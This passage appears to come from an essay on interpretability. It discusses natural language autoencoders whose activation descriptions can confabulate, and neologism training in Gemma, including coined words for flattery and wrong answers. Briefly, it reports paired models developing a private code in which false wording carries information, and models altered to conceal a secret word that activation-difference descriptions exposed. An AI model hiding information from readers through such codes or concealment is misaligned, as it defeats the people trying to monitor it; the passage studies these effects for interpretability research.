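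This comes close to measuring projection directly. False descriptions got good reconstruction scores almost as easily as attempts at true ones, so a good score alone is very weak evidence that a description is true. This is probably because both sets quoted the last token correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about that token still reached 67%. The model was small and the training data was limited. Descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate, but while 64% of their claims about themes were plausible, only 24% of their claims about details were.

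Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why this can happen. A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the second model to rebuild the activation. Replacing the rest with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. They compare this with Kripke's example of the metre. People once used a stick in Paris to fix which length "one metre" referred to, but a description of the stick doesn't give the meaning of the term.

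The two models can develop a private code, in which false wording carries information between them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently came to rely on such wording in artificial tests with known answers. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Its alternative scores a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, which kept the descriptions useful and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

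The descriptions can still be informative. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that others had altered to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the differences between the altered and original models' activations revealed the word in most cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of Claude's state partway through a rhyme. They then steered Claude with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, and the rhyme changed to match about half the time. But the support for the descriptions came from a word the researchers already knew in the first study and from steering in the second, not from the reconstruction score.

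### Coining a word for a machine's concept

The remedies so far all produce labels in ordinary English. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is the underlying problem. They start from the premise that people and machines sort the world differently, so even a good human label will be wrong in systematic ways. For example, OpenAI researchers called one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment-M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment. They also cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

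Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words may work in place of a new word, but they compare this to having to define "house" every time one mentions a house. A single word is quicker to use and can combine with others, as in "houseboat".

Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues create an embedding **e** for the new word, freeze the rest of the model, and adjust **e** to minimise

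$$\text{mean}\,[\,L(x,\; y_{\text{chosen}},\; y_{\text{rejected}})\,]$$

Here *x* is a request containing the new word, and the two *y*'s are the chosen answer, which shows the desired concept, and one that doesn't. The loss *L* is lower when the model favours the chosen answer. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

To capture one of the model's own concepts in a new word, "good-M", researchers had Google's Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When Gemma was then asked for "extremely good-M" answers, it gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" answers. Gemma had seen no examples with "not", so the new word did combine with others. But the difference is modest, and a comparison with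 the ordinary word "good" would show how much the new word adds.

A coined word of this type is a new input that produces a certain behaviour, not a label for a feature. It is much like the artificial direction that an engineer tunes until Claude talks about the bridge. The word's embedding didn't exist before training, so the model wasn't using it to represent anything. The people who choose the examples also determine the word's function. Most of the words in these experiments, such as those for longer or more varied answers, stood for human concepts from the start. *Concept Tokens* (2026) goes further and trains new words on definitions that people have written.

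### Asking what the new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B and asked the model to explain them. They asked it for synonyms and put a dozen open questions to it about each word. A stronger model then condensed the answers to those questions into one explanation. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the word in a request and measured whether it changed Gemma's answers in the same way as the word did. The figures below are shares of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples.

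| Concept | New word | Explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma had been given only answers that went with these words, never a description of them. It still described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". So a model can sometimes describe in English a concept it has learned only from examples.

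The check is less strict than it looks. The explanation for wrong answers scored higher than the word itself, but it also included instructions to misspell words, write random strings of characters and refuse to answer. An instruction to write gibberish isn't the same concept as being wrong.

In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word coined for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never encountered the coined word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but makes little sense to people. An English word chosen by a model can therefore mislead English speakers. If Claude called one of its features "lack",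 a reader would probably think the feature was about absence.

### Using a word before anyone defines it

Suppose researchers coined the word "brond" for whatever makes the bridge feature active. The word wouldn't read the Golden Gate Bridge into the feature, but without a standard for using it, the researchers couldn't say whether the feature's weak response to Alcatraz was a mistake. At this stage "brond" would be little more informative than the catalogue number 34M/31164353. If someone then explains that a passage is brond when it is about the bridge, that explanation is itself a label and needs the same tests as any other. The "M" in sentiment-M postpones this problem less well, because most readers will still think of sentiment.

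People could also learn a word without a definition, by studying passages with the feature's activity marked, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. They could then be tested, and might fail, on how brond some new passages are. If their ratings matched the feature's activity, including on landmarks and on restaurants named after the bridge, they would have learned its pattern without forcing it into an existing concept.

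If people learned to use the coined word "brond" perfectly, this would show that they sort passages the same way the feature does, but it would not settle what the word refers to. Two of them could agree about every passage even if one took "brond" to mean "about the Golden Gate Bridge" and the other took it to mean "like what people write about the Golden Gate Bridge".
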